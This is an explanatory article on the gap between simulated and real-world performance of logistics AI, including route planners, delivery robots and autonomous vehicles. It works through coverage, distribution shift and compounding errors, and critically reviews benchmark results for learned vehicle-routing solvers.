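# Why logistics AI that passes simulation tests can fail in real weather, traffic and mechanical faults

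## How simulated tests differ from real operation

Logistics companies use software to decide how goods and people move, and increasingly use autonomous machines to move them. A route planner decides which van visits which address, and in what order. Mathematicians call this the vehicle routing problem, and the aim is to minimize cost within limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. A dispatch system matches incoming orders or ride requests to drivers minute by minute. Warehouse robots carry shelves and bins to packing stations, delivery drones fly single parcels to customers' homes, and driverless trucks and taxis use public roads. Some of these systems follow hand-written rules, some are neural networks trained on examples, and many combine the two.

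Developers test all of these systems largely in a simulator, a program that generates artificial operating conditions and computes the results of a system's decisions in them. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), a dissertation on drones and four-legged inspection robots, lists the drawbacks of field trials as cost, time, scale and risk. Developers can also simulate the same storm a thousand times in an afternoon, whereas in a real city they would have to wait for the few storms that occur each year.

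The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system performs in a simulator and how it performs in real operation. Robotics practitioners in a survey that MazraehKhatiri cites put this gap among their top concerns, along with the difficulty of reproducing field failures in simulation. The two concerns are closely related, because if engineers cannot reproduce a failure in their simulator, testing there would not have revealed it beforehand.

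### The usual sequence of tests

Developers normally test a new system first on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. This is usually true of learned solvers, which are neural networks trained on many example problems to produce routes directly. Each benchmark problem stands alone, so a bad answer to one has no effect on the next. Simulation usually allows a closed-loop test, in which the system's own actions change what it meets next. For example, a robot that blocks an aisle at 9:00 has a queue behind it at 9:05.

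After simulation, developers test the real machine on a track, under conditions that staff have staged. They then run a supervised pilot on real streets or in a working warehouse, with a person ready to take over, before moving to unsupervised use. Route planning and dispatch software has no test track, so companies tend to move it straight from simulation to a limited live trial in one depot or city.

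Each stage of testing replaces something artificial with the real thing, which exposes new faults. Sanghi (2026), in *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles*, describes this from an engineer's perspective. Replayed sensor data preserves one order of events, and simulation usually has cleaner timing than a vehicle. Bench tests may show that the computer copes with an average load, but dense traffic, logging and health checks can all need processing time in the same second. On the vehicle, the clocks of different sensors drift apart and vibration shifts a camera slightly. The driving software may also treat the vehicle as ready for a command while it is still recovering from a fault. Often nothing visibly breaks, but the vehicle brakes late. Sanghi gives no failure counts, so the article is evidence that such faults exist but gives little indication of how common they are.

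A supervised pilot covers only the weeks and streets on which it runs, so a pilot from May to September does not test the system on ice.

Regulators have begun to write the sequence into law. The United Nations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, and must keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment (UN News, 2026). The proposal for one of the regulations, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world testing together, as well as a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

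### Average loss and the missing share

Comparing simulated and real results requires a common measure, here called the loss, which is whatever the operator wants less of. It could be the number of minutes a van arrives late, or 1 for a failed delivery and 0 for a successful one. The average loss is the sum, over all conditions, of how often each condition occurs times the system's loss in that condition. The real loss is this sum calculated with real frequencies and outcomes, and the simulated loss is the same sum calculated with the simulator's frequencies and outcomes.

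In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) use "performance gap" for the difference between a system's average performance in simulation and in reality, and "reality gap" for differences between the two environments, such as in friction or sensor noise. The distinction is useful because a system can perform well in reality even though the simulation never matches it exactly. For example, a system that copes with a range of friction values can do well on a real floor even if the simulator used the wrong friction value for it.

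Now suppose that a share q of real conditions never occurs in the simulator at all. Coverage, the share of real operating conditions that the tests represent at all, is then 1 − q. Every real delivery happens either in a covered condition or in a missing one, so:

real loss = (1 − q) × loss on covered conditions + q × loss on missing conditions

If 1% of real deliveries occur in conditions missing from the simulator (q = 1%) and the system fails on half of them, those conditions add 0.01 × 0.5, or half a percentage point, to the overall failure rate. If the system also fails on 1% of deliveries in covered conditions, its real failure rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.5% = 1.49%, about one and a half times the simulated rate. For a company with 100,000 deliveries a day, the missing conditions would account for 500 failed deliveries daily. Running the simulator for longer does not reveal these failures.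 A million independent runs would reduce the standard error on the 1% figure to about a hundredth of a percentage point, but they would still measure only the covered conditions.

The formula is only the law of total probability, but researchers have studied it formally. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, divide the conditions met in use into those inside the training data and those outside it, and write the total loss as the sum of two terms. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply the same split to accuracy in deployed systems. Their "blind" share includes conditions with too few samples as well as those with none.

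Nobody has a list of the conditions a simulator lacks, so it is hard to estimate how often they will occur in real operation. Pal and colleagues do this with Good–Turing estimation, in which the chance that the next observation belongs to a type never seen before is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose a company logs 10,000 real routes, sorts them by weather, roadworks and traffic, and finds 100 combinations that occurred once each. About 1% of future routes will then have a combination that is absent from the log and from any simulator that only replays the log.

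*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded traffic scenarios a dataset needs before it contains, with a chosen confidence, every category above a given frequency. For a single category that occurs on one trip in 10,000, a 95% chance of recording it at least once requires about 30,000 trips.

These estimates depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides conditions into types. Rain, for example, can be treated as one condition or split into fifty. In data from wearable motion sensors, Pal and colleagues found that finer definitions of a condition made coverage look worse. Under their finest definition, about 95% of expected use fell in conditions with fewer than five samples. An estimate of q is therefore probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

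### Distribution shift and the limit of reweighting

A simulator can include every condition found in real operation, but in the wrong proportions. Distribution shift is any difference between the mix of conditions a system is trained or tested on and the mix it encounters in use. Of its several kinds, two matter most here because they need different solutions.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to a given input stays the same. Suppose a parcel company trains a route planner on ordinary weeks, when each van carries 120 parcels, and in December each van leaves with 180. The best order for any list of stops is the same as it would have been in June, but the training data included very few lists as long as December's.

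Under concept shift, which Fang and colleagues call class-posterior shift, the same input calls for a different response than before. The van has the same 120 addresses and departure time on Monday as on Friday, but the council has closed a bridge, so Friday's best route is now a bad one. More data from before the closure won't help and may make the planner worse, because all of it trains the planner to use the bridge. The kind of shift can depend on what the system observes. If the planner receives a live feed of road closures, the closed bridge is a new input with its own correct route, and the problem becomes covariate shift.

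Statisticians have a standard correction for covariate shift, which goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2001). It weights each test result by how often its condition occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in the test. For example, a simulator for delivery robots might generate 90% dry runs, with a 1% failure rate, and 10% wet runs, with a 5% failure rate, for an average failure rate of 1.4%. If the real city is wet 40% of the time, the tester multiplies each wet result by 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each dry result by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and gets 2.6%. This estimate is right for the wetter city if the simulated failure rates are correct, and it requires no new runs.

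Reweighting simulated results to match real conditions works only if the simulator covers those conditions. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states that any input that can occur in use must also have some chance of occurring in the training data. If streets flood on 1% of days and the simulator never generates a flood, the weight for floods is 0.01 divided by zero, and there are no flood results to apply it to. Fang and colleagues prove that when real conditions extend beyond the training data, the reweighted loss is strictly lower than the real loss for every classifier, because the missing conditions contribute zero to the sum. Their proof concerns training and assumes a loss that is always above zero, but the inequality holds for any fixed classifier, so it also applies to test scores. Rescaling the weights to add up to one would give the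 loss on covered conditions only, which still excludes floods.

Conditions that are very rare in simulation can also make estimates of real-world performance unreliable. If floods occur in one simulated run in 10,000 but on one real day in 100, matching the real frequency means giving each simulated flood about 100 times its original weight. A single lucky run can then change the overall estimate considerably.

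How a system behaves outside the region its training data cover is partly a matter of luck. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which red and blue points lie in four squares. They drew 200 training points from the two squares on the left, plus one validation point from each of the four. When the squares on the right repeated the colours on the left, reweighting worked very well. When the colours on the right were reversed, a reweighted classifier that carried the left-hand pattern across was right on half the points, the same as guessing. The training data had the same form in both versions, so the experimenters could not have used them to determine which version they faced. The paper's remedy is to collect at least a few examples from the missing region and add them to the loss as a separate term. A delivery company whose training data lacked floods would therefore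 have to collect data from some real ones.

### When small errors feed on themselves

Many of the conditions a vehicle faces result from its own last action. When a van drifts toward the kerb, its camera view becomes slightly unusual. If its training data came from careful human drivers, few of the recorded images show the road from that position, so its next steering command is more likely to be wrong. That error makes the following view even more unusual. The same problem develops more slowly in dispatch software. If the software sends too many drivers to one district at noon, the other districts start the afternoon short of drivers.

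*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how errors accumulate in systems that learn by copying an expert. Suppose such a system picks a wrong action with probability e in the situations the expert encounters. If errors had no after-effects, a task of T steps would produce about T × e of them. But one error can carry the system into unfamiliar situations, where it may keep making errors until the task ends. This can start at any of the T steps and affect up to T steps, so the expected number of extra errors can reach T² × e. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is 10 errors rather than 0.1. This is the worst case, though some problems do reach it.

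Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developers let the learner act, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these examples to the training data, retrain, and repeat. After enough rounds, the total penalty for the learner's mistakes grows roughly in proportion to u × T × e, where e is now measured on situations the learner reaches and u is the penalty for one wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. DAgger helps a lot when recovery is quick and u is small, as when a courier misses a turn and loses two minutes. But if a van drives into deep water and gets stuck, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in general, even one that can question the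 expert as it learns.

A benchmark of recorded situations measures e but not the growth. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls low error on recorded data necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, which scores a four-second plan made from one recorded frame, the four models with a score planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When all six models had to drive the turns in three closed-loop simulators, they passed 36% on average and the best passed 68%, although the closed-loop pass mark was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

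Several of the researchers' checks point to feedback as the cause. One model's plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it drove on from its own positions. Turning the car by 4° at the junction entry made the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. When the researchers corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, the models passed about half of the turns they had failed. The same correction with a random sign fixed almost none.

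Gao and colleagues also retrained a lane-keeping model to make turns. Its pass rate in one simulator rose from 19% to 51% after training on recorded drives, and to 76% after DAgger training in the simulator. Leaving out the examples from situations the model itself reached while driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points across the three simulators, so those examples account for only part of the gain. The study shows that a benchmark can mislead about closed-loop driving, but because both kinds of test are simulations, it doesn't show how closely closed-loop simulation matches driving on a street.

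### A route with 20 legs

Much can go wrong even when a simulator has the average nearly right. For example, consider a delivery route with 20 legs and a deadline of 240 minutes. In the simulator, each leg takes 10 minutes, so the route takes 200 minutes every day. In reality, each leg has a 10% chance of taking 20 minutes instead. The average leg then takes 11 minutes and the average route takes 220, which is still within the deadline.

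The share of late days depends on how the slow legs are distributed. Suppose first that they are independent, as when a parked lorry blocks one street but does not affect the next. Each slow leg adds 10 minutes, so the van is late only if five or more of the 20 are slow. By the binomial formula, this happens on 4.3% of days. On about three-quarters of those days, exactly five legs are slow and the van is 10 minutes late.

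Suppose instead that storms cause the slow legs, and that storms occur on 10% of days and slow every leg of the route. Each leg is still slow 10% of the time, but on storm days the route takes 400 minutes and the van is 160 minutes late. On all other days it is on time.

| | Mean route time | Late days | Average delay on a late day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, every leg 10 minutes | 200 min | 0% | none |
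| Slow legs independent | 220 min | 4.3% | 13 min |
| Storm slows all legs together | 220 min | 10% | 160 min |

Promising delivery within 260 minutes instead of 240 cuts late days from 4.3% to about 0.2% if slow legs occur independently. When storms slow the legs together, late days stay at 10%, and on those days the van is still 140 minutes late.

The example also shows that a large q can do little harm if the loss on the missing days is small, because the harm depends on the product of the two. With independent slow legs, 88% of real days contain at least one slow leg, which the simulator never generates, but about 95% of those days still end on time. With storms, only 10% of days are missing from the simulator, but the van is late on all of them.

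### Three sources of error

A simulated score can be wrong because the simulator leaves conditions out, because it models them wrongly, or because the score measures the wrong thing. The 20-leg route illustrates all three. The simulator with uniform 10-minute legs leaves out slow legs. If the developers add them, giving each leg an independent 10% chance of being slow, the frequency and the average will be right. But in a stormy city the simulator would still predict 4.3% late days instead of 10%, because it wrongly treats slow legs as independent. Mean route time is the wrong measure because it is 220 minutes in both the independent and stormy cases, while customers care about late days.

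Modelling errors of this sort are common in robotics. According to a survey by Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators typically ignore random disturbances or treat them as simple noise, and so miss the way real disturbances cluster in space and time. The researchers also note that simulators rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops under load and varies with temperature and age, and typically leave out wear. A warehouse robot with an old battery may therefore accelerate more slowly than it did in simulation. Training can make the problem worse, because a system that learns in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

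The driving results of Gao and colleagues may show something similar. Five of their models had a "home" simulator, one on which the developers trained or reported results. Those models passed 64% of turns in their home simulator and 36% in the other two. Developers tend to keep the version that scores best on the test they use, which could explain part of the difference.

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, uses a finer classification. Its "distribution gap" corresponds to conditions left out of the simulation. It divides wrong modelling into a dynamics gap, where the simulated machine moves differently from the real one, and an observation gap, where the simulated sensors give different readings from the real ones. It also includes an objective gap, where success in simulation is not real success.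 In the monograph's example, a robot pushes a part in to the right depth and the simulator counts this as a success, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

The finer division is useful because each gap has its own check. Engineers can find a dynamics gap by sending identical commands to the simulator and the real machine and comparing the responses. They can find an observation gap by comparing sensor readings in matched situations. Breaking down real results by condition shows where failures cluster, and so which conditions the tests lacked. To find an objective gap, engineers can compare the simulator's successes with what physically happened. All of these checks need real data, which is scarce, and engineers cannot use the trips they tuned a simulator on to show that the tuning was accurate.

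## Learned route planners tested with traffic and accidents

Most published tests of learned route planners use artificial delivery problems. Each problem has a depot, a set of customers and vans of fixed capacity, and many add time windows, the hours in which each customer accepts a delivery. Researchers usually place the customers uniformly at random in a square and assume that vans drive in a straight line between them. The training and test problems normally come from the same generator. A good score therefore gives little information about how a planner would perform in a city with rivers, one-way streets and a rush hour.

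### How a learned solver builds a route

The Attention Model (2019) and POMO (2020) are two learned solvers that later studies often use for comparison. Both build a route one stop at a time. A neural network first turns each stop's coordinates and order size into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list by comparing it with those of the other stops. A smaller network takes the van's position and remaining capacity and gives every stop that the van could visit next a score, u. The solver converts the scores into probabilities:

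probability of visiting stop j next = e^(u_j) / (sum of e^(u_k) over every stop k still allowed)

If three stops remain, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. In its fastest mode, the solver adds the most probable stop to the route, updates the van's position and load, and repeats until no stops remain. It never revises a choice, so it can plan a route with 100 stops in a fraction of a second.

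Both solvers learn by building routes for randomly generated problems, so they don't need examples of good routes. Training makes the choices in a route more likely when the route is shorter than expected. For the Attention Model, the expected length is that of the route it builds by always choosing the most probable next stop. POMO plans the same problem from many different first stops and compares each route with their average length. If three starts give routes of 100, 104 and 108 km, the average is 104 km, so the choices in the 100 km route become more likely and those in the 108 km route less likely.

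This procedure lowers the average route length on the generator's problems but does not reward good routes on other problems. If customers are always evenly scattered in training, the network can learn patterns that only work for that layout. POMO also receives coordinates rather than driving times, so its routes can only reflect travel times that are predictable from the stops' positions. If a river separates two neighbouring stops, POMO's inputs do not show it. Like the closed bridge in the earlier example, the river is a concept shift for POMO but only a covariate shift for a solver that also reads a table of driving times.

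### How search-based solvers differ

OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimization library, needs no training. In a common configuration, it builds a rough first route by repeatedly adding the link with the shortest travel time, then tries thousands of small changes, such as moving a stop to another van or reversing part of a route. It uses the problem's table of travel times to evaluate each change and keeps those that reduce the total. When no small change helps, it adds artificial penalties to some links to steer the search toward different routes, and it stops at a time limit.

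OR-Tools is not trained on earlier problems, so an unusual customer layout is less of a difficulty for it than for POMO. However, it needs computing time for every new problem, and its routes are only as good as its table of travel times. If the table lists a bridge crossing as two minutes and the bridge is jammed, OR-Tools will still send vans over it.

### SVRPBench's artificial traffic

Heakl, Shaaban and colleagues (2025), in *SVRPBench*, released a benchmark of more than 500 delivery problems with artificial traffic, ranging from 10 to 1,000 customers. The time to drive between two places depends on when the van leaves:

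travel time = distance / speed + congestion × random factor + number of accidents × delay per accident

The congestion term follows a daily curve with peaks at 8:00 and 17:00. It is also multiplied by 1 − e^(−distance/50), which rises from about 0.1 for a trip distance of 5 to 0.63 for a distance of 50. The random factor comes from a log-normal distribution, which produces many small delays and a few large ones. Away from the peaks, its median is 1 and it exceeds 1.64 one time in 20. At 8:00, it exceeds about 1.84 one time in 20. Accidents happen at random, most often around 21:00, and each adds between half an hour and two hours.

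About 60% of the customers are homes, whose time windows cluster around 8:00 and 19:00, and the rest are businesses, with windows around 13:00. The researchers tested six solvers (OR-Tools, POMO, the Attention Model and three older methods) and averaged each result over five random draws of the traffic. Of the older methods, nearest neighbour with 2-opt sends the vehicle to the closest remaining stop, then improves the route by reversing sections of it. Ant colony optimization builds many random routes, favouring links that appeared in earlier good ones. Tabu search makes small changes and temporarily forbids undoing them.

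In the table, cost is the total travel time of all vans. The feasible share is meant to be the share of problems in which a solver met every time window and capacity limit.

| Solver | Cost, all problems | Cost without time windows | Cost with time windows | Feasible, all problems | Feasible, 500 or more customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Tools | 40,259 | 9,500 | 71,019 | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Ant colony | 40,567 | 10,385 | 70,748 | 69.0% | 50.0% |
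| POMO | 40,650 | 10,359 | 70,942 | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Nearest neighbour with 2-opt | 40,708 | 10,399 | 71,016 | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Tabu search | 40,788 | 10,494 | 71,082 | 69.0% | 50.0% |
| Attention Model | 41,358 | 11,236 | 71,481 | 91.0% | 83.5% |

The feasible shares are not comparable between solvers. In one group of 200-customer problems, OR-Tools and ant colony optimization both broke a constraint for 10.1% of customers, yet the detailed results list OR-Tools as 89.9% feasible and ant colony as 0%. The figures for OR-Tools and nearest neighbour are always 100% minus the share of customers affected, while those for ant colony and tabu search appear to be the share of whole problems without a violation. OR-Tools' 98.4% is therefore probably the share of customers without a violation. Its share of whole problems would probably be much closer to 69%.

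### Does the benchmark show a 20% loss?

The summary results in SVRPBench don't support its abstract's statement that POMO and the Attention Model "degrade by over 20% under distributional shift". Across all problems, POMO's routes cost 1.0% more than those from OR-Tools, and the Attention Model's cost 2.7% more. On problems without time windows, the gaps are 9% and 18%.

These gaps don't measure degradation either. That would require comparing a solver's gap on problems like those it trained on with its gap on different ones. Heakl and colleagues acknowledge that they have no standard procedure for assessing distribution shift. The closest comparison in their results is between problems with one depot, which the learned solvers trained on, and problems with several. On problems without time windows, the summary averages imply that POMO's gap to OR-Tools fell from 11.7% with one depot to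 6.5% with several, and the Attention Model's fell from 21.8% to 14.8%.

The overall gaps look small mainly because problems with time windows have route costs about seven times as high and so dominate the average. On those problems, OR-Tools may hardly have searched. Its costs match those of nearest neighbour with 2-opt to within 0.02% in every group. It also stopped after about 4 to 13 milliseconds on ten-customer problems with time windows, compared with a full second on those without. It probably failed to find a route, and the test program substituted the answer from nearest neighbour with 2-opt. If so, the results for problems with time windows show POMO nearly tying with that simpler method rather than with OR-Tools.

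The paper's figures for the learned solvers are inconsistent. OR-Tools' average cost on large problems, 101,255, is exactly the mean of the eight groups in the appendix. For POMO, the appendix lists only four of those groups, and their costs add up to 1.32 million, so its average over all eight would be at least 165,000 even if the other four costs were zero. The summary gives 101,409. The appendix lists a POMO cost of 184,656 on problems with 1,000 customers and no time windows, seven times that of OR-Tools. The appendix also has oddities, such as a lower POMO cost for 200 customers than for 100.

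In the tables, OR-Tools found cheaper routes than either learned solver on most problems without time windows. The size of its advantage is unclear, and neither set of results shows a basis for a figure of 20%.

The benchmark also gives little evidence about the effect of traffic itself. It does not include the same problems without delays, so the results can't separate the effect of congestion from that of problem size or layout. For problems with time windows, the learned solvers were trained with the same kinds of delay as in the test, so they were not tested on unfamiliar traffic. The reported variance in each solver's total cost between random runs is only 0.1 or 0.2, on costs of about 40,000. If those variances are in the units the paper defines, the random delays and accidents barely affected the totals.

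### Training on real street networks

In *RRNCO*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of training data more clearly. They picked 1,000 street locations within a nine-square-kilometre area in each of 100 cities and used open-source mapping software to compute driving distances and times between every pair. One-way streets and turn restrictions make the trip from A to B differ from the trip back. Their solver, also called RRNCO, builds routes stop by stop as POMO does, but takes these distances and times as input along with coordinates. They trained it on 80 of the cities.

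On new problems from those cities with capacity limits but no time windows, RRNCO's routes cost 3.5% more than those of PyVRP, a specialized search program. OR-Tools' routes cost 4.1% more than PyVRP's. Routes from POMO, with its original training on scattered points and straight lines, cost 23% more.

RRNCO differs from POMO in both design and training, so that comparison cannot show which one matters. A further experiment varied only the training data. It tested MatNet, an older learned solver that takes a table of distances as input, on single-vehicle routes in real cities. MatNet's routes were 111% longer than those of the search program LKH3 after training on random artificial tables, but 4.0% longer after training on real street data. RRNCO's routes were 7.7% longer than LKH3's after training on artificial distances made uneven by random noise, and 1.8% longer after training on real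 distances. In the 20 cities that neither solver had trained on, the gaps after training on real data were slightly larger, at 4.2% for MatNet and 2.3% for RRNCO.

The street networks are real, but the driving times were computed by mapping software rather than measured in real traffic, and each pair of places has one fixed time for all hours of the day.

### OR-Tools' failures with changing travel times

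Son and colleagues also tested solvers on delivery problems with SVRPBench's traffic model, in which travel times change while the vans are out. OR-Tools found no feasible solution for 75.8% of the problems, even with 1,000 seconds for each. RRNCO solved every problem in 0.2 seconds, at an average cost of 601. The researchers present this as a practical advantage of learned solvers when time is short.

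A shortage of time is unlikely to explain this, however, because nearest neighbour with 2-opt met every constraint on every problem within 10 seconds, though at a cost of 970. Feasible routes were evidently easy to find, and a search program that started from that method's answer would have had one immediately.

A more likely cause is that OR-Tools does not handle travel times that vary with the hour. *KAYROS* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026), a report on a solver for such travel times, points out that OR-Tools has an unfinished feature for them. The OR-Tools maintainers say the feature doesn't work and they will remove it. Son and colleagues restarted OR-Tools from its latest feasible route whenever the travel times changed, so each plan used travel times that would soon be out of date.

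A small example in the KAYROS report shows why route planners should account for travel times that change during the day. A van visits two customers, the first of whom accepts deliveries from hour 4. If the van leaves at hour 0, it waits two hours outside the first customer and returns at hour 8. If it leaves at hour 2, it doesn't wait and still returns at hour 8, so the driver works six hours instead of eight. If it leaves after hour 3, the morning rush delays it past the second customer's time window. A planner with one fixed travel time per street would not detect that a slightly later departure makes the route impossible.

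The learned solvers did not all do well on this test either. GOAL's developers had trained it on ordinary problems with time windows. Without further training, its average cost was 1,319, well above that of nearest neighbour. RouteFinder reached 602 after Son and colleagues adapted it to the new problems. The standard version of RRNCO reached 601 without such adaptation, which is good evidence that some learned solvers can cope with changed conditions. However, these problems used straight-line distances, so the test did not combine real streets with changing traffic.

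### How time limits and problem types change the ranking

On the street-network problems without time windows, RRNCO had a smaller gap to PyVRP than OR-Tools did, at 3.5% compared with 4.1%. With time windows added, OR-Tools' gap fell to 1.4% while RRNCO's rose to 3.7%. Time windows rule out most routes that look short on a map. OR-Tools can repair a route that reaches a stop late, but RRNCO cannot change a stop it has already chosen.

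Computing time also matters. In that test, OR-Tools had 20 seconds per problem on one processor core, whereas RRNCO took 26 seconds on a graphics processor for all 1,280 problems. A parcel company that plans overnight has time for 20 seconds per problem, but a dispatcher who has to replan 500 routes after a road closes may not.

*On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues, 2025) compared four learned solvers with the search programs LKH3 and HGS at time limits of 0.7, 5 and 50 seconds per problem. There were 14 test sets, each with 128 problems of 100 stops. Half of the sets were single-vehicle tours and half had capacity limits. The researchers drew the stops for each problem from a fixed pool of between 200 and 10,000 locations, much as a carrier serves changing selections of its regular clients. They trained the learned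 solvers on problems from the same pool.

On one set of problems with clustered customers, the learned solver NeuOpt produced routes 6.1% more expensive than those of HGS after 0.7 seconds, 0.4% more expensive after 5 seconds and 2.0% cheaper after 50. NeuOpt benefits greatly from extra time because it improves a complete route step by step. BQ builds routes stop by stop, and on evenly scattered customers its gap fell only from 1.8% after 0.7 seconds to 1.7% after 50, while LKH3's fell from 2.8% to 1.7%. BQ would therefore rank clearly ahead of LKH3 under the short time limit but tie with it under the long one.

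In the study's most striking result, POMO beat HGS by 3.9% on the clustered set after 50 seconds, and a version of POMO with added search beat it by 4.2%. No learned solver beat HGS on any of the other six capacity-limited sets. The result is also hard to reconcile with HGS's performance elsewhere. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that HGS came within 0.3% of the best known cost on average over 99 benchmark problems with fewer than 1,000 customers, when allowed a third of a second per customer, or 33 seconds for 100 customers. A shortfall of 4% after 50 seconds may reflect something in the set-up, and the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to choose a planner.

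Training on recurring customers did not consistently help. Solvers trained on the fixed pool of customers beat the same solvers with ordinary training in 13 of 24 comparisons with a 10-second limit. The versions trained on the fixed pool usually did worse when customers were evenly scattered.

### Unfamiliar customer layouts

*MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the widest of these tests, with 179 shifted settings. The settings change customer locations, order sizes, van capacity or time windows, one kind at a time. Each setting has 128 problems with 100 customers. All the settings are artificial, and none involves traffic.

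On problems with capacity limits, POMO's routes cost 2.8% more than LKH3's on average, and 0.9% less when customers were evenly scattered, as they were in its training. But POMO did very badly on a few layouts. When the customers lay on a thin ring around the depot, its routes cost 43% more than LKH3's. When they lay in two narrow strips, the gap was 7% if the strips held equal numbers of customers and 51% if one held three times as many as the other. Widening the unequal strips reduced the gap to 2%. It would be hard to guess from a map which of these layouts POMO could handle, so a company with one oddly shaped delivery area would learn little from the average.

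POMO's normalization layers were part of the cause, along with its narrow training data. These layers, which are common in neural networks, rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard average and spread. POMO calculates both separately for each problem, over that problem's stops. Yi and colleagues replaced the layers with ones that use statistics from many problems together, and kept the training data the same. The average gap fell from 7.1% to −0.8% over the ring layouts and from 8.3% to 1.2% over the strip layouts.

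Their own solver, MixRoute, is POMO with a mixture of three kinds of normalization. It also trained only on evenly scattered customers, and its average gap on capacity-limited problems was 0.7%. But it did worse than POMO when the widths of the time windows differed from those in training, with a gap to HGS of about 12.6%, compared with about 7.7% for POMO.

Larger and less regular problems are harder still. On problems with 15 to 1,000 locations from CVRPLIB, a public benchmark collection, the average gap to the best known routes was 11.8% for POMO and 7.9% for MixRoute.

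Ba and colleagues found a similar drop in a wider comparison. On evenly scattered customers, every learned solver they tested that builds routes stop by stop beat two simple rules, nearest neighbour and random insertion. They then used 338 varied benchmark problems. In the group with capacity limits and between 1,000 and 10,000 customers, which has only five problems, seven of the ten learned solvers that build a route in a single pass did worse than nearest neighbour. On the 109 single-vehicle problems of the same size, BQ's gap was 19%, compared with 15% for random insertion. BQ's gap had been 2.3% on 1,000 evenly scattered customers. The researchers ran these solvers in their fastest mode, without the extra search that some can add, so the results are a low estimate of what the solvers can do.

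### Training on more varied problems

One remedy is to train on more kinds of problem. Some researchers give extra weight to the layouts on which the solver does worst, and others alter problems to expose its weaknesses. A method called AMDKD trains several networks, each on one kind of layout, and then uses them to teach a single network.

Yi and colleagues tested a version of POMO trained with AMDKD. Its gap was 5% on the thin ring, compared with 43% for ordinary POMO, and 2% on the unequal strips, compared with 51%. It did almost as well as ordinary POMO on evenly scattered customers. Its average gap on capacity-limited problems was 1.4%, half of POMO's but above MixRoute's 0.7%. In this comparison, a better network design therefore reduced the gap more than varied training did, at least for 100 customers and artificial layouts.

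Training on varied data mainly helps a solver handle the features that were varied. The learned solver LEHD had a gap of 4.0% when van capacity changed, and a version trained on varied capacities and time windows had a gap of 1.7%. On stretched or skewed maps, the retrained version had a gap of 1.9%, compared with 0.5% for the original. Adding more customer layouts to a carrier's training data is therefore unlikely to prepare a solver for roadworks or rush hour. MatNet improved from 111% to 4.0% because it was trained on real street distances, the feature that had been missing.

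Training on simulated traffic has the same limit, because the solver learns the simulator's version of traffic. An extended version of RRNCO takes three snapshots of simulated travel times as input, such as the morning peak, noon and the evening peak. Its average cost on the changing-traffic problems was 594, about 1% lower than the standard version's 601. The snapshots came from the same traffic model as the test, so the gain might not hold in a real city.

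### Measured traffic

SVRPBench uses a fairly simple simulation of traffic. Heakl and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out bottlenecks, congestion that spreads from street to street, and drivers who change route in response. Its formula calculates the delay on a trip from the trip's length, the time of day and chance. In a real city, a crash on a bridge slows the approach roads, then the streets that drivers use to avoid them, and a van with ten stops nearby is late for all ten. The formula assigns an accident to one trip at one departure time rather than to a place, so a van that leaves a minute later on the same road may meet no delay.

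As with the 20-leg route, the benchmark therefore probably understates how many routes run very late, even if its average delay is right.

Some benchmarks use measured speeds instead. Blauth2024, which Rascoussier and colleagues describe and have added to a public collection, consists of 40 delivery problems whose travel times come from speeds recorded by Uber. Measured speeds show when and how much each street slows down, including whether neighbouring streets regularly jam at the same time, so researchers don't have to assume that every street follows the same daily curve.

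In Blauth2024, the departure time fully determines how long a trip takes, so a crash that closed a road for two hours one Tuesday appears at most as a slight slowing of that road's usual speed. The benchmark therefore has realistic regular traffic but no unexpected delays. SVRPBench does include unexpected delays, but they follow an invented pattern. A more realistic test would replay the speeds of many individual days, including bad ones, so that delays on neighbouring streets occur together as they did in reality.

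The KAYROS report also introduces Poryos2026, a set of 1,080 problems on the street networks of five cities. The traffic is artificial, but the problems come in matched versions with fixed and time-varying travel times. Researchers can run a solver on both versions to measure how much the traffic alone worsens its performance, which they could not determine from SVRPBench's results.

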